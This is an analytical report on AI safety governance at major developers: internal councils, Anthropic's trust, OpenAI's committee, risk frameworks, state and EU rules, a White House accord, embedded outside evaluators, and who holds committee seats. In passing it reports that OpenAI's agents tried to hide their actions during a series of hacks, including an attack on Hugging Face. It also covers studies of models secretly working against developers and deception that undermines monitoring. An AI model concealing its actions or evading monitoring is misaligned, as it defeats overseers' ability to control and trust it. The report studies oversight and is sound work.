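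Anthropic says in its prospectus that it restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and decided not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It presents these as the company's own choices, and neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have had a part in them.

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed management. It has not announced removing a director, rejecting a policy or asking for a delay, and no departed trustee has publicly complained of being ignored. The trustees may have settled disagreements in private, as Kolter did at OpenAI, where the disagreements became public only when a lawyer questioned him under oath. No one has questioned Shah in court about such disagreements. The clearest known exercise of the trust's power is its appointment of three directors,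 all of whom Anthropic's executives publicly welcomed.

Opposing management will also become harder. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within 12 months. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic bases its plans on AI that improves AI and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A director who wanted to slow that work for safety reasons would be challenging the core of the business.

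The listing also gave employees shares they can sell, some from the first day of trading. In November 2023, a planned share sale gave OpenAI's staff a strong reason to want Altman back. Anthropic's employees now have a similar interest in the share price and, if thezvi is right, votes that can help overrule the trust.

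## Councils run by executives at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, relies mainly on its own executives for safety oversight. They lead the councils that review its research, and a forum inside the laboratory approves its models for release. By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee has no OpenAI employees on it, and Anthropic's trustees own no part of Anthropic.

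Managers have run these councils from the start, so management can't gradually take control of them. Better questions are whether council members can stop a colleague's project, and whether the staff who test the models can report bad results to them without being penalized.

### Google DeepMind's four bodies

Google has described four bodies that deal with AI safety at Google DeepMind or above it.

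| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs | Reviews research, projects and outside collaborations, and advises the teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures |
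| Launch Review forum | A forum within Google DeepMind | Reviews new models and approves their release |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers of Google and directors of Alphabet, its parent company | Advises Alphabet's board and management on the long-term effects of AGI |

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a "longstanding internal review group". The council checks projects against Google's AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it intends to develop AI. Google updated those principles in 2025, so management both writes the standard and judges whether its own projects meet it.

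In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that this council works closely with the AGI Safety Council on the laboratory's most important projects. Legg is one of the post's four authors. He therefore leads both a body that assesses the dangers of AGI and some of the research meant to build AGI. Nobody at Google is likely to know more about the subject, but he can hardly be detached about it.

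Neither council appears to make the final decision on a release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum approves new models, and the many products built on them are reviewed separately. The forum is the only one of the four that Google describes as approving anything.

The AGI Futures Council is the most likely of the four bodies to include outsiders, because some company directors are not employees. However, it can only make recommendations to Alphabet's board and management, and its subjects include scientific "moonshots" and spreading the benefits of AI as well as safety. The other three bodies are part of Google DeepMind, so their leaders presumably answer to whoever runs the laboratory.

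Google DeepMind also has a written policy on catastrophic risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, and lists four versions of it between May 2024 and April 2026. According to a summary on the website ConductAtlas, a model with dangerous capabilities needs a safety case approved by an "appropriate corporate governance body" before general release. That body is probably the Launch Review forum, but the phrase could also describe other bodies.

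The vague wording matters because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Since the framework refers only to an unnamed "appropriate" body, it is hard to show that the wrong people approved a model. If it named the forum, Google could not send a model to a more lenient group of managers without violating the framework or publishing a new version. The April 2026 version added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement. The analysis still considers the new version an improvement overall, partly because it requires stronger security against insiders.

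Google does publish its reasons for some approvals. When it released Gemini 3, it issued a report on how it had tested the model for severe risks and why it considered the model safe enough. Google says the UK AI Security Institute had early access and several outside evaluators assessed the model. But a report issued with a launch can only explain an approval. If the forum rejected a model or sent it back for two months, there would be no launch to report on, and the best evidence of the forum's independence would stay inside the company.

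### A new head and a transferred team

In early August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since co-founding it, gave up day-to-day control and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on the future of AGI. Pichai also told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

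Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company in which Google is investing. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who had helped lead the Gemini project, joined him. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) notes that the changes came as Google struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that staff in London were shocked and that some wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether.

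Kavukcuoglu is responsible for developing Gemini, and the forum that approves Gemini models belongs to the laboratory he runs. Hassabis had the same conflict of interest, but his standing as a founder also gave him some power to resist Google. He can still give advice, but the safeguard his reputation provided weakens when he stops making the daily decisions, even if every council keeps its members.

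The co-option share can overstate the independence of a council like this. It was designed for directors, whom a chief executive can't simply reassign, but the co-chairs, Ibrahim and Helen King, are both executives in the laboratory Kavukcuoglu runs. Both held senior posts before he took charge, so if they have stayed on, neither counts as co-opted and their council would score as fully independent of him.

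Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that in early September Google would move DeepMind's "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. In *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, Drecksler (2026) credits the story to the Journal's Erin Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing the move.

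Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarizes the Journal's report more fully. Members of the team feared that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and so would not know which questions to ask. They also thought the move would make their research less independent. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in the laboratory, but Google refused. The company said that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to "inform safety for our models and products".

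Google can reasonably cite the Columbia accident investigators, who wanted NASA to take technical safety decisions away from the people responsible for the Shuttle's schedule and budget. By their reasoning, moving testers out of the laboratory that builds Gemini should help, because the head of Gemini development would no longer control their pay and promotions.

But the investigators also wanted those safety engineers to have their own funding and authority over technical requirements. In its statement, Google mentions only informing safety. Global affairs staff also have to persuade lawmakers that Google behaves responsibly, so a finding that a chatbot harms some of its users could be as unwelcome there as in the laboratory. In that case, the team would have lost access to the developers, and its new manager would still have reasons to dislike bad news.

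Google had made nearly the opposite argument in April 2024, when it said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that an earlier ethics team, which worked inside global affairs, lost its leader at the start of 2024 and that Google began to restructure it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form.

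Within about two and a half years, Google moved safety staff into the laboratory to bring them closer to it, then moved a large team out. Either arrangement might work, and large companies reorganise often. Staff reportedly complained about the effects of the move out, but did not accuse Google of punishing them for a finding. The people doing the tests could object to the move, but they could not stop it or opt out. A council that depends on their results has reason to worry, because it could lose its best source of information even if its own membership stayed the same.

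### What Microsoft and Meta put in writing

In 2023, Microsoft also relied heavily on insiders, through its Aether committee, its Office of Responsible AI and the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Meta had an outside board, but its binding powers covered posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models. Both companies later published frameworks for catastrophic risk, as developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

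In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared these frameworks with those of ten other developers. They scored each of the 65 criteria from 0%, if a framework did not mention the subject, to 100%. A company scored higher for writing "we will" than for "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups that count equally toward the overall score. One group, risk governance, covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits the result.

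| | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

Microsoft did better on governance than on most other subjects and ranked fourth of the twelve. It scored 25% for mentioning a post similar to an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main job is to oversee risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and the median score was zero. Microsoft ranked first on internal audit, while Meta scored zero.

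Meta had the highest score, 41%, for modelling how an AI capability could lead to a catastrophe. Its framework describes threats such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network. Because Meta had considered the dangers in some detail, its low governance score is harder to attribute to a lack of interest in risk. The framework contains much less about the people and checks needed to control that risk.

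Most of the twelve frameworks provided for little independent oversight, such as a board committee on AI risk or internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks left it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether anyone has overruled a safety reviewer. As the last row of the table shows, a company that adopted the best existing governance practice on each point would score 75%, nearly four times the median. This suggests that the low scores reflect choice as much as difficulty.

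These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. Google DeepMind came tenth on governance even though Google has described four safety bodies elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which xAI promised to share its evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

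Another weakness of the ranking is that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall and second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they published their reasons for every score so that readers can check them. The connection matters little for Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it is a reason for some caution about G42's high marks for its committee of managers.

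Meta has since rewritten its framework, publishing the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The company announced it alongside a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. If Meta judged Muse Spark by the new rules, outsiders saw the standard and the result on the same day, so they had no chance to say beforehand what the model ought to pass. Only Meta's own staff would know whether the rules had changed during testing.

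### Whether insiders can check their own company

Insider councils can respond to problems faster than outside committees. Suppose a tester discovers three days before a launch that a new model gives beginners useful help with a chemical weapon. A colleague on an internal council might hear about it the same afternoon, understand the test without a briefing and get engineers working on a filter by evening. A committee of part-time outside directors might not meet until the following week. Insiders can also advise a team while a project is still an idea and easy to change, as Google DeepMind's two councils do.

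People are also more likely to follow decisions made by executives. Axon ignored an 8 to 4 vote by its outside advisers, and OpenAI's staff forced its directors to reinstate a chief executive they had lawfully dismissed. If a chief operating officer tells a team to wait, the team will normally wait, because her job already lets her give such orders. Someone who cares mainly about preventing accidents might reasonably prefer a council of powerful managers to a panel of distinguished outsiders with no authority over staff.

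However, people may not act on what they know. OpenAI employees saw several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test go on. They had better access to the evidence than any outside director, but they interpreted it with the expectation that the test would continue.

The harder case is when managers disagree about what to do with a clear result. In the chemical weapons example, suppose the filter doesn't work well, a competitor has just released a similar model and the head of the laboratory wants to launch anyway. An employee on the council can object in the meeting. If she loses, she can accept the decision, complain to someone more senior or resign. An outside member with another career can also resign, and usually risks much less by explaining why.

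Speaking out may be especially hard at Google DeepMind. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report from November on the laboratory's non-disparagement agreements, which forbid staff to criticise the company. Many employees in London had to sign one to get the job. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the agreements, and some compared them to George Orwell's *1984*.

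Google may never enforce these agreements against staff who raise safety concerns, and British law may not let it. One employee told the Post that the purpose was "to basically intimidate people" even if the clause had no legal force. That is one person's view of Google's motives, but the agreements could plausibly have that effect, because few people want to challenge a company of Google's size over a contract. DeepMind's health reviewers, by contrast, had signed no non-disclosure agreements, and they criticised the company in print every year.

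Councils made up of insiders can have some independence, because managers do not all share the same interests. Ibrahim and Helen King do not run the Gemini team, and their council could well reject a project that the team badly wants, much as a university review board can turn down a professor's study. Similarly, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz said the company had given up sales on Aether's advice.

The criticism is much stronger for decisions that the head of the company or laboratory cares about. The members' authority comes from their management posts, and the person they would have to refuse can take those posts away. A council like this can make a cautious chief executive's policy work better, and it can catch mistakes. But when the chief executive decides to accept a risk to keep up with a competitor, the members have no protection if they refuse.

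## Laws, accords and outside evaluators, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025 a developer could usually rewrite its safety committee's charter, or close the committee, without asking anyone. Google, for example, ended its advisory council with a note on a blog post. OpenAI gave up part of this freedom in October 2025 when it accepted the two attorneys general's terms, but those terms apply only to OpenAI. California, the European Union and Illinois have adopted broader rules, six companies have signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

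### California's law and its whistleblower rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with over 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry out the rest of the framework.

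The law doesn't require a committee, so a developer could probably satisfy the governance item by putting one executive in charge. But if a developer promises in its framework that a board committee will approve every release, releasing a model without that approval breaks the law. The developer can still withdraw the promise, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let it make the change first and explain it afterwards. A developer can therefore still close its committee, but if the framework mentions the committee, it now has to disclose the change publicly.

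Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum had been $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of late amendments. An earlier draft, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, also required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and its own suspicions.

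The whistleblower rules may help committees more than the rules on frameworks do. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company later dismisses her and she shows in court that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

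Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for these reports. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This gives directors a legal right to some unfavorable information that managers might prefer to withhold. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter gets whatever the company's directors regularly receive, so the reports should reach him too. Anthropic's trustees are neither officers nor directors, so they would have to ask for the reports.

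A manager on an executive council like Google DeepMind's may well count as a protected employee. If she warns the head of the laboratory that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and he demotes her for it, she has a case. Her case is much weaker if he demotes her for voting against a release because she thought the tests were inadequate. These rules don't protect outside committee members, because they are not employees. The rules also don't include outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may safely report. That gap matters more since OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about contact with such groups.

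The state may hear little about dangerous tests. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury if it undermines the developer's monitoring and materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their actions during the summer's hacks, so it is arguable whether OpenAI had to report the hacks. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential.

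### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its safety chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risk. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties another way, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

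Signatories to the code promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code defines "state-of-the-art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). Read literally, this is a demanding standard for committees, and the low governance scores that Stelling and colleagues gave most frameworks suggest that developers are far from meeting it.

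A sample framework by METR shows what the code calls for on internal oversight. It has headings for defining who is responsible for systemic risk, giving those people appropriate resources, promoting a healthy risk culture and protecting staff from retaliation. California's law does not address resources, and a lack of them had weakened NASA's safety offices before the Columbia accident.

But "appropriate" and "healthy" are hard to enforce. A developer can give its committee three analysts and call that appropriate, and the AI Office would have to show that it isn't. The sample framework's headings also don't specify who should choose the committee's members.

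### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, after California and New York. Illinois was the first to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

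According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act's whistleblower rules and a requirement to file a disclosure statement with the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. The act also has rules on the auditors' access, their reports and what the developer must publish, according to LegiScan's summary. It sets civil penalties but doesn't let private individuals sue.

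If a developer's framework promises that its safety committee will see every evaluation report before a launch, an auditor could compare the committee's papers with the company's test records and find that some reports never reached the committee. At present, an outsider would learn this only from a leak or a lawsuit. From 2028, an auditor with a right of access will look every year, which is more often than federal inspectors visit most research review boards.

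A compliance audit won't show whether the commitments in the framework were adequate. A company that promises its committee a quarterly summary would pass by delivering one. Under a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside reviewers would judge whether a very large developer's framework and governance practices are adequate. The text dates from July 2026 and had not become law.

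The developer also hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the pollution experiment. The act requires the auditor to be independent, which should rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A developer could reduce this pressure by letting its safety committee choose the auditor, as audit committees at listed companies have done since 2002.

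The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws similar enough to act as a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. That standard could disappear, since California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

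The accord's text comes closer than California's law to requiring a safety committee. OpenAI and Anthropic already had one, so they have little to change in this respect. Google, which has relied on councils of executives, could have more to change. But nobody could go to court to enforce the accord if a signatory closed its committee.

The accord has had at least some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its outside evaluators in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Such promises may also carry legal weight under older laws against deceiving the public. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies partly on these laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements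 about the safety of its testing and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the state wins, a company that advertises a safety committee and then ignores it would risk a similar claim.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Developers have usually brought in outside evaluators after most of a model's training, shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. At that stage an evaluator can test what the model does but has little chance to see how it came to do it, or how staff used earlier versions. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can examine both training and internal use.

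In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments require outside testing of AI models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency could block the dangerous ones. He modeled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has real authority. But the agency's record at Boeing is also a warning, because it left much of the checking to Boeing employees.

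On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law or its competitors. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match him. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access" to internal systems.

OpenAI seems to have been the first to put the idea into practice. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in detail:

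- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for secretly working against their developers, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
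- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

### What OpenAI promised and what it gave

Altman's phrase was short, so one has to compare the pilot with what an employee at OpenAI would normally have.

| | A researcher employed by OpenAI | The assessors in the pilot |
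|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Broad access for daily work | Selected models, data and records for an agreed question |
| Conversations | Can talk to colleagues freely | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others |
| Internal messages | Uses Slack, the company's chat system | No access to Slack |
| Time | Open-ended | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
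| Publication | Needs the company's permission | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request that confidential evidence be removed |

The assessors get less than an employee does on every point except publication. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She thought this mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for slightly better access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's promise.

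The rule on conversations could matter most for oversight. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a training run, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what information was missing.

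Apollo did obtain some useful protections. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may also publicly describe the limits of its access. It believes a truly independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, TecnoAndroid reports.

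OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's caution is understandable, since a group that works with several developers could carry one company's secrets to another.

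The researchers are right that the pilot falls short of the promise. It is still much more than most developers offer, and OpenAI started it voluntarily. The pilot's terms in 2027 will be a better test, because OpenAI will then find it harder to attribute narrow access to inexperience.

The choice of subjects limits what the four assessments can show about safety committees more than the missing chat messages do. As thezvi points out, none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They should produce good evidence about models, but very little about whether Kolter's committee saw that evidence or acted on it. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closest to covering this, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions.

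### How far the rules reach

Of the five things an outsider can check about a committee, the new rules and programmes help mostly with the information it receives.

| | What it can secure | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Staff warnings reach directors, and the company must respect any veto in its framework | Appointments, membership, and whether a veto exists at all |
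| European code | Someone has defined responsibility for risk and the resources to carry it out | Whether that person can defy management |
| Illinois law | From 2028, a yearly check on whether the committee works as the framework describes | Whether the framework describes a strong committee |
| White House accord | A public promise of a board committee and an outside auditor | Whether to keep the promise |
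| Embedded evaluators | Evidence about models that management did not produce | Whether the committee receives it and acts on it |

The biggest gap concerns how committee members are appointed and removed, given the research on co-opted boards. A legislature could require fixed terms and allow removal only for misconduct, as Schuett and colleagues recommended. This would make it safer for members to disagree, though no law can ensure that they will.

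Lawmakers could at least require developers to disclose internal disagreement. California already makes large developers publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers don't have to disclose in the report whether anyone inside the company objected. If they had to, the public might have learned sooner about the two delays that Kolter's committee requested.

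## Who held the seats: testing the claim that technical experts gain control

The new laws and accords let developers decide who sits on a safety committee. If technical experts are gaining control of these bodies, membership lists should show at least part of the change. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are the only safety bodies whose membership can be traced through developers' announcements from founding to December 2026.

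### Who counts as an expert

Strictly defined, an AI specialist is someone who has done research in AI or AI safety. A looser definition also includes people who have made a career in software, computer security, engineering or the physical sciences. An insider is anyone the developer employs at the time.

The two rules most often give different results for technology founders. Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded Quora, counts only under the looser rule, as do Sam Altman and Bret Taylor. D'Angelo probably follows a technical briefing better than most lawyers would, but running a software company doesn't teach anyone to spot the flaws a safety committee badly needs to catch, such as a test for dangerous biological knowledge that was too easy.

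Matt Knight, who ran security at OpenAI, and Paul Nakasone, who led US Cyber Command, also count only under the looser rule. So does Christopher Stubbs, the physicist who joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026. Stubbs says he uses AI tools in his research every day (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), but using a model is different from studying how models fail.

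Under both rules, work in policy or medicine does not count as technical expertise. This excludes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer who, as Anthropic noted when he became a trustee, had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. He is excluded because the claim is about technical experts, though he may understand the dangers better than many engineers do. Former employees count as outsiders, including Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021.

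### OpenAI's committee

| Version | Members | Insiders | AI specialists (strict) | Outside AI specialists | Technical members (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9 | 6 (67%) | 4 (44%) | 0 | 8 (89%) |
| June 2024 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) | 0 | 9 (90%) |
| September 2024 | 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) |
| September 2026 | 5 | 0 | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) | 4 (80%) |

In June, OpenAI added Nakasone to the original nine members when he joined its board. The committee's members stayed the same when it moved to the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025.

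Experts' share of the seats did not grow overall under either rule. Under the strict rule, it fell from 44% to 25% and then rose to 40%. Under the loose rule, it fell from 89% to 80%. If Knight counts as an AI specialist, experts under the strict rule held a majority of five of the nine seats in the first version, and they have not held a majority in any later version.

OpenAI removed the experts it employed from the committee and gradually added outside specialists, whose share of the seats rose from zero to one in four and then two in five.

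The first group was close to the chief executive. Observer reported in May 2024 that two of the five technical managers, Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, had resigned when the directors dismissed Altman and returned when he did. The other three, Lilian Weng, John Schulman and Knight, had signed the staff letter threatening to leave. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told Observer that she didn't expect the other members to have anything like an equal voice with Altman in charge. The committee thus had its largest share of AI specialists when it was probably least able to resist him.

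Christiano's appointment alone accounts for the rise in the specialists' share of seats from 25% to 40%. The last row includes D'Angelo, Nakasone and Nicole Seligman on the assumption that they still serve. OpenAI has announced no departure, but the OpenAI Foundation named only the chair, Zico Kolter, when it described whom Christiano would work with. If one of the other three has left without an announcement, specialists would hold half the seats.

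### Anthropic's trust

| Date | Trustees | AI specialists (strict) | Technical members (loose) | Chosen by Anthropic's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 5 (100%) |
| December 2023 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) | 4 (100%) |
| April 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (100%) |
| June 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (75%) |
| January 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (33%) |
| July 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 (25%) |
| August 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (33%) |
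| October 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |

The trust has had no AI safety researcher since Christiano left in April 2024. The share of safety researchers rose to 25% in December 2023 only because another trustee left. Under the looser rule, Stubbs brings the share back to 25%. Counting AI policy would add Cuéllar and perhaps the two trustees from national security, Jason Matheny and Richard Fontaine, but the result would then depend almost entirely on how broadly one interprets the trustees' biographies.

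Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, says the company intends the trustees to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Anthropic listed the same four fields when it announced the trust in 2023, but the one trustee who had done AI safety research left two and a half years before the filing. An investor reading the prospectus would probably expect at least one trustee to have worked in AI safety, although Anthropic could reply that trustees learn the subject while they serve. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, has had more than three years to do so.

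The trustees haven't put AI researchers on Anthropic's board either. Of the three directors Anthropic has said they appointed, Jay Kreps ran a software company, Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Anthropic describes Vas Narasimhan as a physician-scientist. Narasimhan sits on the safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, who comes from finance and government. That committee has no technical member under either rule. The board's best-known AI researcher is Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whom the other directors are supposed to oversee.

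Of the outsiders who have served on OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, only Kolter and Christiano have met the strict rule. Two people are too few to support the claim that technical experts gain control.

### The co-option share at OpenAI

Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and the company created its committee five years later. Every member therefore joined the committee under him, so its co-option share is 100% by definition. Calculating the share from the date each member joined OpenAI's board is more useful.

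| Member | Joined the board | Under Altman? |
|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo | Before March 2019 | No |
| Seligman | March 2024 | Yes |
| Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes |
| Kolter | August 2024 | Yes |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Yes |

$$\text{September 2024: } \frac{3}{4} = 75\% \qquad \text{December 2026: } \frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

Counting from Altman's return in November 2023 gives the same figures. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found an average of 47% on the boards of American companies, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so OpenAI's committee is about one standard deviation above the average.

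Their second version weights members by time served. In months, with D'Angelo's service starting no later than March 2019, it gives:

$$\text{September 2024: } \frac{6+3+1}{6+3+1+66} = \frac{10}{76} \approx 13\%$$

$$\text{December 2026: } \frac{33+30+28+3}{33+30+28+3+93} = \frac{94}{187} \approx 50\%$$

D'Angelo joined earlier than assumed here, so the true shares are slightly lower. Although only one person joined in those two years, the weighted share nearly quadrupled, mostly because the 2024 members stayed in their seats.

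The rising share of co-opted members does not by itself show that Altman was taking over the committee. Christiano's arrival raised the share from 75% to 80%, yet he wrote that week that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to make the danger acceptable. Kolter, who also counts as co-opted, testified that the committee had formally asked for two delays. If D'Angelo retired and an even harsher critic replaced him, the share would reach 100%.

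The formula includes the date of an appointment but not who made it. Seligman joined in March 2024, when the board consisted of D'Angelo, Taylor and Lawrence Summers, none of whom worked for OpenAI. Altman may have had a say in her selection, but he had no vote. Christiano joined while OpenAI still had an obligation to Delaware to appoint a second Foundation director who had no vote on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

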